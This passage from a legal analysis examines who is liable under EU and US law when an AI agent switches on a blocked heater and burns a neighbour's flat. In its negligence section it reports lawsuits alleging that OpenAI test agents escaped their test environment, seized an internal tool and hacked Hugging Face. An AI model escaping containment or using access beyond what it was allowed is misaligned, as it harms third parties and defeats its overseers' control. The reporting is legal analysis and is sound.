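On that reading, consent would hardly matter for any modern device, and the exceptions in recital 18 would have almost no effect. Recital 19 suggests a narrower purpose, to keep the heater itself within its maker's control after the sale. A maker that can still update a heater may be liable for a defect that appears later, but the ability to update it doesn't amount to consent to every agent that connects. The wording of Article 4(5) is unclear, though, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to settle what it means.

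The consent test determines how many companies the neighbour can claim from. If only the agent is defective and the heater's maker did not consent, the neighbour can claim the 140,000 from the deployer and, if the model was defective, from the developer. If the maker consented, the neighbour can also claim the full amount from the maker, which then has to seek recourse from the others. This additional claim matters most if the deployer is bankrupt.

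The test may also discourage manufacturers from vetting agents. A heater maker that examines agents and approves the safest ones becomes liable for their defects, while one that lets any agent connect without examining it does not. The second maker still risks liability, because a court judging the heater's own safety must consider other products that people can be expected to use with it. But a cautious legal department could easily conclude that approving agents isn't worth the added liability.

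The table assumes that only the agent is defective.

| What the heater's maker did | Did it consent to the agent? | Is it liable for the agent's defect? | Can the user claim for the ruined heater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran its own server and advertised the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presented the agent as part of the heater, to be downloaded separately | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joined a platform that later admitted outside agents | Probably not, unless the contract allowed it | Probably not | Probably, from the agent's seller |
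| Recommended a brand of agent on the box | Not by that alone | No | Yes, from the agent's seller |
| Supported an open standard | No | No | Yes, from the agent's seller |
| Knew of an unofficial connection and left it alone | No | No | Yes, from the agent's seller |

### The ruined heater and other damage

The last column comes from Article 6(1)(b), which covers damage to property but not damage to the defective product itself. If the heater was defective, the user can't recover its price from the maker under the Directive, but may still have a claim under the sales contract or a warranty.

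If only the agent was defective, the heater counts as other property that the agent destroyed, and the user can generally claim for it. But a second exception excludes claims for a product damaged by a defective component that the product's maker connected or agreed to. The maker's consent therefore gives the user another company to sue for the burnt flat but removes the claim for the heater. This leaves the user better off if the heater was cheap, but the lost claim would be worth more if the agent had ruined a heat pump.

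If the agent and the heater were both defective, the text allows two readings. The deployer would argue that nobody has to replace the heater because it was a defective product. The user would argue that, in a claim against the deployer, the defective product is the agent, and the heater is something the agent burnt. The user's reading makes more sense, because otherwise the deployer would benefit from another company's mistake.

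Only natural persons can claim under the Directive. A company that owned the flat next door would need another legal basis. A neighbour who works from home can claim for a laptop they also use privately, but not for equipment they use only for work. Lost family photos count if restoring them costs money, or if nobody can restore them. An insurer that has paid the neighbour can take over the claim, so the party suing the deployer may well be an insurer.

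The Directive covers financial losses that result from injury or property damage, such as the cost of a hotel while builders repair the flat. It does not cover purely financial losses. If the agent runs the heater for a month in an empty flat without causing damage, the user cannot recover the cost of the electricity under the Directive. The person whom the OpenClaw agent removed from a gym's waitlist would have no claim either. National contract or fault law may provide a remedy.

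### Makers outside the Union

Many heaters and most leading agents come from outside the Union. Their makers are still liable under the Directive, but suing a factory in another continent and then collecting the money is slow and expensive. Article 8 therefore gives the victim substitutes inside the Union:

1. The importer, which first places the foreign product on the Union market, and any authorised representative that the maker has appointed in writing.
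2. If there is neither, a fulfilment service provider, which is a company that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product.

A shop that sold the heater becomes liable only if the victim can't identify any of these companies in the Union, asks the shop for a name, and gets no answer within a month. An online marketplace can be liable on the same terms, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the heater.

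These rules work better for heaters than for agents. A heater from China normally passes through an importer, and someone has to store and deliver it. A consumer can subscribe to an American agent directly from its maker, so no one needs to store it, and the maker arguably places it on the Union market itself. Unless the maker has appointed a representative for the purpose, the neighbour may have no one in Europe to sue in its place.

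The neighbour is in a much better position if a European company sells an agent that runs on an American model. The neighbour can sue that company as manufacturer of the whole agent and leave the company to pursue the model's developer.

If every liable company is bankrupt or has disappeared, member states may pay victims from a compensation scheme, but the Directive doesn't require them to set one up.

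### Open-source and self-built agents

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers publish an agent in a public code repository and a user installs it, the neighbour can't sue the volunteers under the Directive. Under recital 14, a non-profit organisation that distributes the software is normally exempt too.

Software isn't exempt merely because it's free. It falls under the Directive if the supplier asks for personal data instead of money, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications specialist who builds his own software, thinks in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a free tool on a company's website probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption. This seems right, because the definition of placing a product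 on the market expressly includes supplying it free of charge in the course of business.

Under recital 15, a company that builds volunteers' software into its own product is liable for defects in that software. If the heater's maker consents to a volunteer-built agent by officially offering a connection to it, a court could therefore hold the maker responsible for the agent, and no other manufacturer of the agent would share the cost of compensation.

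Open-source agents usually need a model, and many users pay for a commercial one, as the man in the gym-booking case presumably did. The model's developer is not exempt just because volunteers wrote the rest of the agent. The neighbour can't easily call the model a component of the agent, because Article 8(1)(b) covers components of a finished product that a manufacturer controls. But recital 36 allows a claim against a component's maker if the component is a product in its own right. The neighbour would have to prove that the model itself was defective, and the developer would blame the volunteers' code, which may have lacked a confirmation step.

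The Directive does not cover a private person who writes an agent for their own home. Article 4 counts someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, but the Directive applies only to products that someone places on the market or puts into service commercially. A neighbour who suffered damage would therefore have to prove that the hobbyist was careless. The same would apply to a user who connected a finished agent to a heater, even if this changed the heater enough to count as a "substantial modification".

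### Businesses that only run an agent

A company that lets holiday flats might use an agent to warm each flat before guests arrive. If it bought the agent, it is a customer and not a manufacturer. Januschewsky concludes, for example, that a tax adviser doesn't become the manufacturer of ChatGPT by using it to prepare letters to clients.

If the letting company's agent causes a fire that burns the building next door, the neighbour can still sue the agent's seller or the heater's maker for a defective product. To sue the letting company, however, the neighbour usually has to rely on national fault law, which the Directive leaves in place. The Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions don't apply to such a claim. The neighbour would have to show, for example, that the company carelessly turned off confirmations or gave the agent control of heaters in rooms that nobody checked. The European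 Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but later withdrew it.

The company can become a manufacturer without intending to:

- If it builds its own agent and uses it in the business, it has developed a product for its own use and put it into service, even if it never sells a copy.
- If it offers guests another company's agent under its own name, it may present itself as the maker.
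- If it buys an agent for answering emails and alters it to operate heaters, this may be a substantial modification, since it changes the purpose and creates a new hazard. It probably isn't one if the seller designed the agent to connect to any tool and assessed that risk.

The AI Act's terms can cause confusion here. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The company that sells the agent in the heater fire is therefore a provider, even though it also puts the agent in consumers' hands. The letting company is a deployer, and the user at home is neither.

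Recital 13 of the Directive treats AI system providers under the AI Act as manufacturers, but doesn't do the same for deployers. A business that runs an agent may therefore have duties under the AI Act without being strictly liable under the Directive. Breaking one of those duties could help a victim prove carelessness, depending on national law.

### The start date and fires under two directives

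Article 2 originally applied the Directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while Article 21 kept the 1985 directive for products placed on the market before that date. Neither directive would have covered a product first placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, closed this gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

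Which directive applies depends on when somebody first supplied the product in the Union for distribution, consumption or use, not on the date of the fire. If a factory delivered a heater to a shop in November 2026 and the user bought it in January 2027, the 1985 directive applies to the heater, because the delivery to the shop was the first supply.

One fire can therefore fall under both directives. Suppose the heater reached the market in 2025 and the agent in February 2027, and the fire happened that March. The neighbour can use the new rules against the deployer but has to sue the heater's maker under the old ones. The old rules require the neighbour to prove the defect without the help of Articles 9 and 10, and they don't contain the test of manufacturer's control. The heater's maker would probably have no strict liability for the agent, even if it had openly approved the connection.

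Januschewsky also points out that the old rules apply a 500-euro threshold to property damage, which the new rules drop, and that only the new rules compensate for lost private data. Lawyers also disagreed about whether software was a product under the old rules. If the agent, too, had reached the market before 9 December 2026, the deployer could raise that question again.

A large enough update can bring an older product under the new rules, but a minor bug fix wouldn't. Under recital 40, a product that changes substantially through a software update or an AI system's continuous learning counts as newly available from the moment of the change. Suppose the maker of the 2025 heater sends out an update in 2027 that lets agents start it remotely. If the maker hadn't considered this in its original risk assessment, and the update makes a fire more likely, the neighbour could argue that the heater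 is now a new product.

Agents change often, so the same question will come up for those launched before December 2026. Replacing an agent's model might be a substantial modification, but fixing a spelling mistake in a menu clearly isn't. The neighbour's lawyer should therefore ask for the version history of both the heater and the agent.

### National laws in December 2026

A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each state then has to pass or amend its own law. The deadline for this Directive is 9 December 2026. Under Article 3, a state's law may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive unless the text allows it.

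The Bundestag passed Germany's new product liability law on 8 October, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. The law covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December, and exempts non-commercial open-source software.

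During the debate, the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, asked for a sentence clarifying that tradespeople who install, maintain or repair products don't normally become manufacturers. It worried that victims would sue the local business that did the work. An electrician who connects a heater to a platform could be sued for the same reason. Recital 39 already protects people who carry out repairs and other work, as long as they don't substantially modify the product.

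Austria is late in implementing the directive. Its justice ministry sent parliament a draft law on 23 October, and the consultation ended on 12 November. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found no government bill on parliament's website. The draft would replace Austria's 1988 product liability act and apply to products that reach the market after 8 December.

The delay could affect claims. Under settled Court of Justice case law, a private person can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If an agent sold in Vienna after 8 December started a fire before the new law took effect, an Austrian judge would have to apply the 1988 act, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as possible. The judge might be able to read "product" as including software, but reading the new presumptions into an act that doesn't contain them would be much harder.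 A victim who lost for that reason could try to claim compensation from the Austrian state. Parliament could also make the new law retroactive, so Januschewsky's advice that software makers prepare as if the new rules already applied seems sensible.

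## Whether the agent is a product in American law, and what can be claimed if it is not

The Directive lists software as a product, so a European court can move quickly to whether the agent was defective. An American court first has to decide whether strict liability applies to the agent. State law governs that question, although the AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

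The heater is clearly a product. The dispute is over whether the agent, the model and the platform's software are products too. If a court decides they are not, the neighbour can still sue for negligence, and sometimes under agency or warranty law.

### Mushrooms and aeronautical charts

Many judges start from section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. The Restatement isn't binding, but courts often follow it. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other items, such as electricity, are products if the way people distribute and use them is similar enough to that of tangible property. Services are not products, even when a company sells them.

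An agent is intangible, so the neighbour has to show that it is similar enough to a physical product. The deployer sells the same software to thousands of strangers who can't inspect it. The deployer can also correct a fault for all of them at once and spread the cost of accidents over their subscriptions. Courts have long given reasons like these for imposing strict liability on manufacturers. The deployer would reply that the agent runs on its own servers, changes constantly and responds to each user's request, which makes it more like a hired service. A claim over an open-source agent that volunteers give away is harder still, because nobody distributes it commercially.

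In the older cases, courts separated things from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The European court reasoned similarly in the horseradish case.

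Yet the same court had treated aeronautical charts as products. *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a plane crash near Las Vegas. The figures on the landing chart were correct, but it showed two views of the approach as if they had the same scale, when one covered three miles and the other fifteen. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chart's maker was liable even though it had accurately reproduced an approach procedure designed by the government. The judges in *Winter* explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also be a product when it fails to produce its intended result, but they didn't have to decide that.

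A heating agent looks more like the chart than the book. It is arguably easier to classify as a product than the chart was, because a pilot still had to read the chart and fly the plane, whereas nobody read the command to the heater. *Brocklesby* also makes it harder for the deployer to avoid liability by blaming the developer's model.

The deployer would cite *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), in which another federal appeals court considered a program that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. A mother alleged that a man released with its help had killed her son. The court held that the program was not a product, partly because it supplied information and recommendations, and partly because nobody had distributed it commercially. But a judge decided to release the man, whereas in the heater fire the software's output switched on the heater.

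### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on whether an AI system is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies ran Character A.I., an app where people talked to chatbots that played fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on it within months, withdrew from his family and came to believe that he was in love with one of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with that chatbot.

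Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

On the first argument, Judge Anne Conway had little Florida law to work with. The state's supreme court follows an older Restatement that gives examples of products, including a water heater, but no definition, so she looked at other courts' decisions. Courts generally refuse to apply product liability to the ideas in films and video games, but some apply it to the software that delivers them. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), for example, a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than the ideas it conveyed.

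Garcia's complaint objected to what the chatbots had said about sex and suicide, and to the app's design. She said the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no proper way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content, and gave its chatbots human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She recognised that the conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

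This distinction between design and content would matter in the heater fire. The deployer could argue that the decision to start the heater was model output and therefore content. The neighbour should therefore base the claim on the agent's design features, such as its ability to start a heater without confirmation or the lack of any check against what the camera had shown.

The free speech argument would be weaker than it was for a chatbot. Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. A command to a heater doesn't communicate an idea, so it is hard to see whose right to receive speech the deployer would be defending.

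### Google as the maker of a component

Google had not sold the app, and it argued that it couldn't be liable for it. Conway let the claim go ahead on the theory that Google had made a component. Florida law gives a claimant two ways to argue this:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- Its maker substantially participated in building it into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm.

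Garcia alleged that engineers first built the app's underlying model while working at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that Character Technologies could not have run the app without Google's computing services. She also alleged that the model's human-like behaviour made the app defective.

Conway distinguished these allegations from a claim that Character Technologies had only used technology similar to a model Google had made public, which would not have been enough. She also cited a case in which the court found that a company's designing car seats with the car's manufacturer was not alone substantial participation.

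Google disagreed with the ruling. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that a Google spokesperson denied that the company had created, designed or managed any component of the app.

The developer in the heater fire is in a different position from Google. The agent runs on the developer's model, so the neighbour wouldn't have to prove where the technology came from. But a developer that sells access to thousands of companies on standard terms may have had no part in designing this agent, so the neighbour would probably have to show that the model itself was defective. If the developer's engineers had helped the deployer connect the model to heaters, the neighbour could also use the second theory.

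Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing by Character Technologies, the app's maker. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models, and on computing services tailored to Character Technologies. The theory wouldn't help the neighbour much against the platform, which offers the same relay to everyone and knew nothing about the drying rack.

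### How the case ended and what it decided

Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims against the app maker, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the court also refused to allow an early appeal. According to *The Warning Label*, by the newsletter writer scenarica, the case then settled, along with others in four states, before any appeals court could review the ruling.

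*Garcia* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which meant assuming that the claimant's allegations were true and asking only whether they would support a claim. Nobody proved that the app was defective, that Google had supplied a component, or that either had caused the death. After the ruling, Character.AI told Legal Newsline's sister publication that the court was not ready to rule on all of the company's arguments. A federal trial court's reading of Florida law also doesn't bind state courts in Florida or elsewhere.

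The same caution applies to the California ruling in *Argast v. Uber Technologies* (McLaughlin, 2023). The judge let a strict liability claim over the Uber app proceed because the claimants had alleged that the app was a product, and she left the evidence for a later stage. She also noted that written trial court rulings have no value as precedent.

Still, the reasoning in *Garcia* has support elsewhere. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats it as an extension of the courts' approach to social media, which was to look at what the software did instead of exempting it altogether. In the federal litigation over social media addiction, the judge asked whether each disputed function resembled a physical product. By contrast, a California court held in *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023) that Facebook was more like a service, but it didn't consider features such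 as the recommendation algorithm. Under the federal judge's approach, an agent's confirmation screen could be a product even if its general conversation was not.

### The chatbot cases of 2026

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco Superior Court. In February 2026, according to The National Law Review, the court coordinated twelve lawsuits that blame OpenAI's ChatGPT for psychological harm and deaths. The cases' official title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings call it "a software-based service".

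Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen more suits against the company in two days of October, eight of them by state attorneys general. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

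In April, a federal court allowed a lawsuit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide to continue. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of a related one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether ChatGPT is a product.

All these cases concern what a chatbot told someone, not a device that software operated. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, says the question is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. An agent that switches on a heater is much more obviously active, which should help the neighbour.

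Courts have handled cases in which software that was part of a machine caused physical harm. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla had sold the car and the software together, so the court didn't need to decide whether Autopilot would be a product on its own. In the heater fire, the deployer sold only the agent, and another company sold the heater.

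### Negligence without a product

A negligence claim concerns how the company behaved, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent is a product. The parties may first dispute whether the company owed the neighbour a duty of care.

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must generally take reasonable care, though the deployer could cite *Winter*, where the publisher had no duty to check its book, to argue that it had no such duty. Florida courts ask whether the defendant created a foreseeable "zone of risk" and could control it. In *Garcia*, Conway found that releasing the app to the public could meet this test. A deployer that lets software start heaters in blocks of flats seems to meet it even more clearly, because fires often spread to neighbours.

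What counts as reasonable care is less settled. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, an American law firm, expects courts to look at how a company chose its AI vendor, tested and monitored the agent, kept people involved and responded to incidents. It also expects the standard to rise as the industry settles on better practices. Letting agents start heaters without confirmation might therefore be defensible in 2026 but not in 2030.

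Much will depend on what the company could foresee. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean report on New York Times coverage, describes legal experts' view that a company may be liable if it knew of a risk and did too little about it. Negligence would be harder to prove if the agent did something even its developer had not expected.

Lawsuits over agents that broke into outside computers show how claimants may try to prove foreseeability. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the state of California both sued. The state's complaint is the California Attorney General's *People of the State of California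 v. OpenAI Foundation*.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on California's computer crime and unfair competition laws and doesn't ask for damages. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. Neither suit claims negligence, but both make factual allegations that a negligence claimant could use.

LASST alleges that the agents reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, and the attack began on 10 July. If this is right, OpenAI had a warning and a chance to stop. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI says LASST's suit is "completely without merit", and the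 courts have not yet decided who is right.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its own incidents on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, an outside firm that had given Anthropic's models internet access during testing. The deployer and developer of a heating agent could make a similar mistake if each assumed the other was testing for blocked heaters.

For the heater fire, the equivalent evidence would be earlier complaints, failed tests or reports of near misses. If three users had told the deployer that its agent had started heaters behind curtains, and the deployer had changed nothing, it could hardly call the fourth incident unforeseeable. Even without such complaints, the danger was well known, because the manual warned against covering the heater. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence in one of the shooting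 cases, that it could not have known what the gunman was planning. The deployer can't use that defence, because nobody in the heater fire had a criminal plan.

Some accidents will happen even when everyone is careful. The lawyer Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. If the deployer had tested thousands of heating requests, added an obstruction check and fixed every failure it found, but the agent still missed this drying rack, a court could find that the deployer had taken reasonable care. The neighbour would then have to bear the 140,000 or claim it from someone else. Strict liability might help, but not automatically, because American tests for defective design also depend on what was reasonable.

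### Why software cannot be a legal agent

In the older, legal meaning of the word, an "agent" is a person or company that agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control, such as a travel agent who books a flight for a customer. Software can't agree to anything in the legal sense, own property or pay damages, so the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them.

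This doesn't free those people from responsibility. In a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada suggested that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for what the chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. In most American states, electronic agents can also legally form binding contracts for the people who use them, even if no human reviews the deal.

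Agency law is harder to apply to accidents than to contracts. An employer normally has to pay when an employee's carelessness at work injures someone, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose a holiday-letting company sends a caretaker to warm a flat, and the caretaker switches on a heater that is touching a drying rack. If the fire spreads next door, the neighbour can sue the company for the caretaker's negligence. If the company uses an AI agent instead, there is no negligent employee, so the neighbour has to prove that the company itself was careless, for example in choosing the agent or letting it run unattended. Oddly, a company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing a caretaker with software.

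Courts could avoid it by treating the agent like an employee for this purpose and judging its conduct as they would a human caretaker's. A caretaker who knew about the drying rack and switched on the heater anyway would almost certainly have been negligent. But this would extend the existing rule, and would be much harder to justify against an individual user at home, who has less control over how the agent works.

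Authority is also a poor test for accidents. Agency law distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives, from apparent authority, which an outsider reasonably infers from the principal's conduct. The user gave the agent access to the heater, but that doesn't mean the user approved a dangerous start. Apparent authority is irrelevant because the neighbour never relied on anything the agent said. A principal can also approve an act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits, but the user gained nothing from the fire.

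*Mobley v. Workday* suggests another way to use agency law, by treating the company behind the software, rather than the software itself, as the agent. Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and been rejected every time. He claimed that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday said that it only supplied software and that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the main claims proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was the employers' agent, since they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its tools.

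The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz sees the ruling as a sign that an AI vendor can be directly liable along with its customers. But the court ruled at the pleading stage and relied on discrimination laws that define an employer to include its agents, and no such definition applies to claims over house fires.

If a court did apply the same idea to the heater fire, the deployer would be acting for the user. This wouldn't protect the deployer, because a legal agent is liable for its own wrongs. The user would be liable for the deployer's wrongs only in limited situations, because people aren't normally liable for the mistakes of an independent contractor whose methods they don't control. In practice, then, the neighbour would be back to suing each of them for negligence.

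### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In California, the developer and deployer in the heater fire couldn't avoid liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own, and neither could the user if the neighbour sued.

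The statute removes a defence but doesn't create a claim, so the neighbour still has to prove negligence or a defect. It doesn't decide whether an agent is a product. It preserves other defences, so defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, the developer could blame the deployer's instructions, and the deployer could point to the drying rack.

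The hardest question is how to separate the banned defence from a permitted one. A deployer can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what the agent did. Its lawyer could support the second argument with the same evidence of unpredictable behaviour that would have supported the first. A judge would have to let the jury use that evidence to decide what the deployer could foresee, while making sure that the jury didn't excuse the deployer simply because no human had chosen the action.

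LASST argues that because OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If the court agreed, AB 316 would begin to work like the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes. The statute's text doesn't clearly go that far, since forbidding an excuse is different from attributing an act to someone.

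The statute also seems not to cover the heater's maker or the platform if neither developed, modified or used the agent. The heater's maker could still argue to a California jury that the agent caused the fire on its own, but that would not answer a claim that the heater should have had a time limit.

### Breach of warranty

A warranty is a promise about what a seller supplies, and a seller who breaks it can be liable without proof of carelessness. The main source of warranty law is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted. An express warranty comes from the seller's own statements. If the deployer advertised that its agent "checks your home before turning on the heat" and the agent did not, the user could claim that the deployer broke that promise. The law also implies a promise that goods from a professional seller are fit for their ordinary purpose.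 If the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement, the law implies a promise that the goods are fit for that purpose too.

Article 2 covers goods, which usually means movable things, so whether the agent is a good raises much the same question as whether it is a product. Courts have often applied Article 2 to packaged software, but less consistently to software that customers use online. If Article 2 doesn't apply, the user can still sue for breach of an ordinary contractual promise.

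Sellers can disclaim the implied warranties, as software terms commonly do in capital letters, and can try to limit the damages they will pay. A clause that excludes damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unfair, but one that excludes damages for harm to the user's property, such as furniture, is not.

The neighbour faces a further obstacle because they have no contract with the deployer. The Code offers states three versions of the rule on who else can claim under a warranty. The narrowest protects the buyer's family, household and guests, and the next protects anyone the product could be expected to affect, but both cover only personal injury. The third also covers other losses, such as property damage. In a state with either of the first two, the neighbour would probably have no warranty claim for a burnt flat unless the state's courts had extended the protection.

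### The heater fire with and without a product

If a court decides that the agent is a product, the neighbour can sue the deployer as its seller. The neighbour need not be a customer, because strict liability also protects bystanders whom a defective product could foreseeably harm. The best evidence of a defect is that the agent could start a heater without confirmation after reading about an obstruction. The neighbour can also sue the developer, but must show that the model was defective or that the developer helped to design the agent. The test runs described earlier could help to divide the blame between the deployer and the developer.

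If the agent is not a product, the neighbour can use the same logs to support a negligence claim. The logs may be strong enough evidence against the deployer that the neighbour doesn't need strict liability. A claim against the developer needs more evidence, such as internal tests in which the model had ignored similar hazards.

Whether the agent is a product would matter more if the evidence of negligence were weaker. If the deployer had tested the agent carefully and had no reason to expect this failure, a negligence claim could fail, while a product claim would focus on the agent's design. The classification would also matter if another company had resold the agent. A reseller that had no way to discover the fault was probably not negligent, but in many states it could still be strictly liable as a seller.

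| Claim against the deployer | The neighbour's 140,000 | The user's 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the agent is a product | Available if the agent was defective | Available, but the user's own carelessness may reduce it |
| Negligence | Available if the deployer was careless | Available, subject to the user's carelessness and the terms of use |
| Agency law | Adds little unless a court treats the agent like an employee | Adds little |
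| Warranty | Only in states that protect outsiders' property | Available if the deployer broke a promise it had not validly disclaimed |

The neighbour can plead both strict liability and negligence at the start. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), one of the chatbot suits, pleads defective design and failure to warn under both. The neighbour's lawyer would probably do the same, except in the few states, such as North Carolina and Virginia, that don't recognise strict product liability in tort. There the neighbour would have to prove negligence even against the heater's maker, or rely on a warranty.

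## Testing the agent and the device for defective design

A strict liability claim requires a defective product. Since nothing broke in the heater fire, the neighbour has to show that the agent, the heater or both had a defective design. A court would judge each product separately, so neither company can excuse its own product by blaming the other's.

### The European and American tests

Under Article 7 of the European Union's Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Recital 30 makes this an objective question about the public at large, so it doesn't matter what this neighbour expected. The test also concerns safety rather than quality, so a heater isn't defective in this sense just because it can't get a room above 16 degrees.

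The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, the relevant safety rules and any recall. Article 7 doesn't rank these factors, so judges have a lot of freedom in weighing them.

Under the consumer-expectation test, one of two that American courts use for defective design, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works best when jurors can rely on everyday experience. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court said that people expect a car not to explode while idling at a stoplight, but ordinary experience doesn't show how a car should perform in every kind of collision. Jurors may have few expectations about language models in general, but they would probably expect an agent not to switch on a heater just after reading that there is laundry against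 it.

Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The Restatement of 1998 requires the claimant to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. This is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence, but it compares two designs:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here P₀ is the probability of the harm with the design the company sold, P₁ is the probability with the alternative, L is the loss, and B is the extra burden of the alternative. If the inequality holds, the company should have used the alternative. The burden includes lost usefulness as well as money. A heater that blocked every remote command would be safer, but buyers who wanted to come home to a warm flat would lose the feature they paid for.

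States combine the tests differently. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant in California can use either test. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectation test and refused to make claimants prove an alternative design. The same agent could therefore be defective in Florida but not in a state that follows the newer Restatement.

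The Directive doesn't require an alternative design either, though a European claimant would be wise to present one. Under Article 7(3), a product isn't defective just because a better one exists or its maker later releases an update. If the deployer adds an obstruction check the week after the fire, the neighbour can't rely on that alone to prove a defect. American federal courts go further and generally don't admit such later repairs as proof of a defect, unless the company disputes that the change was possible.

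### Agents that learn and heaters that agents control

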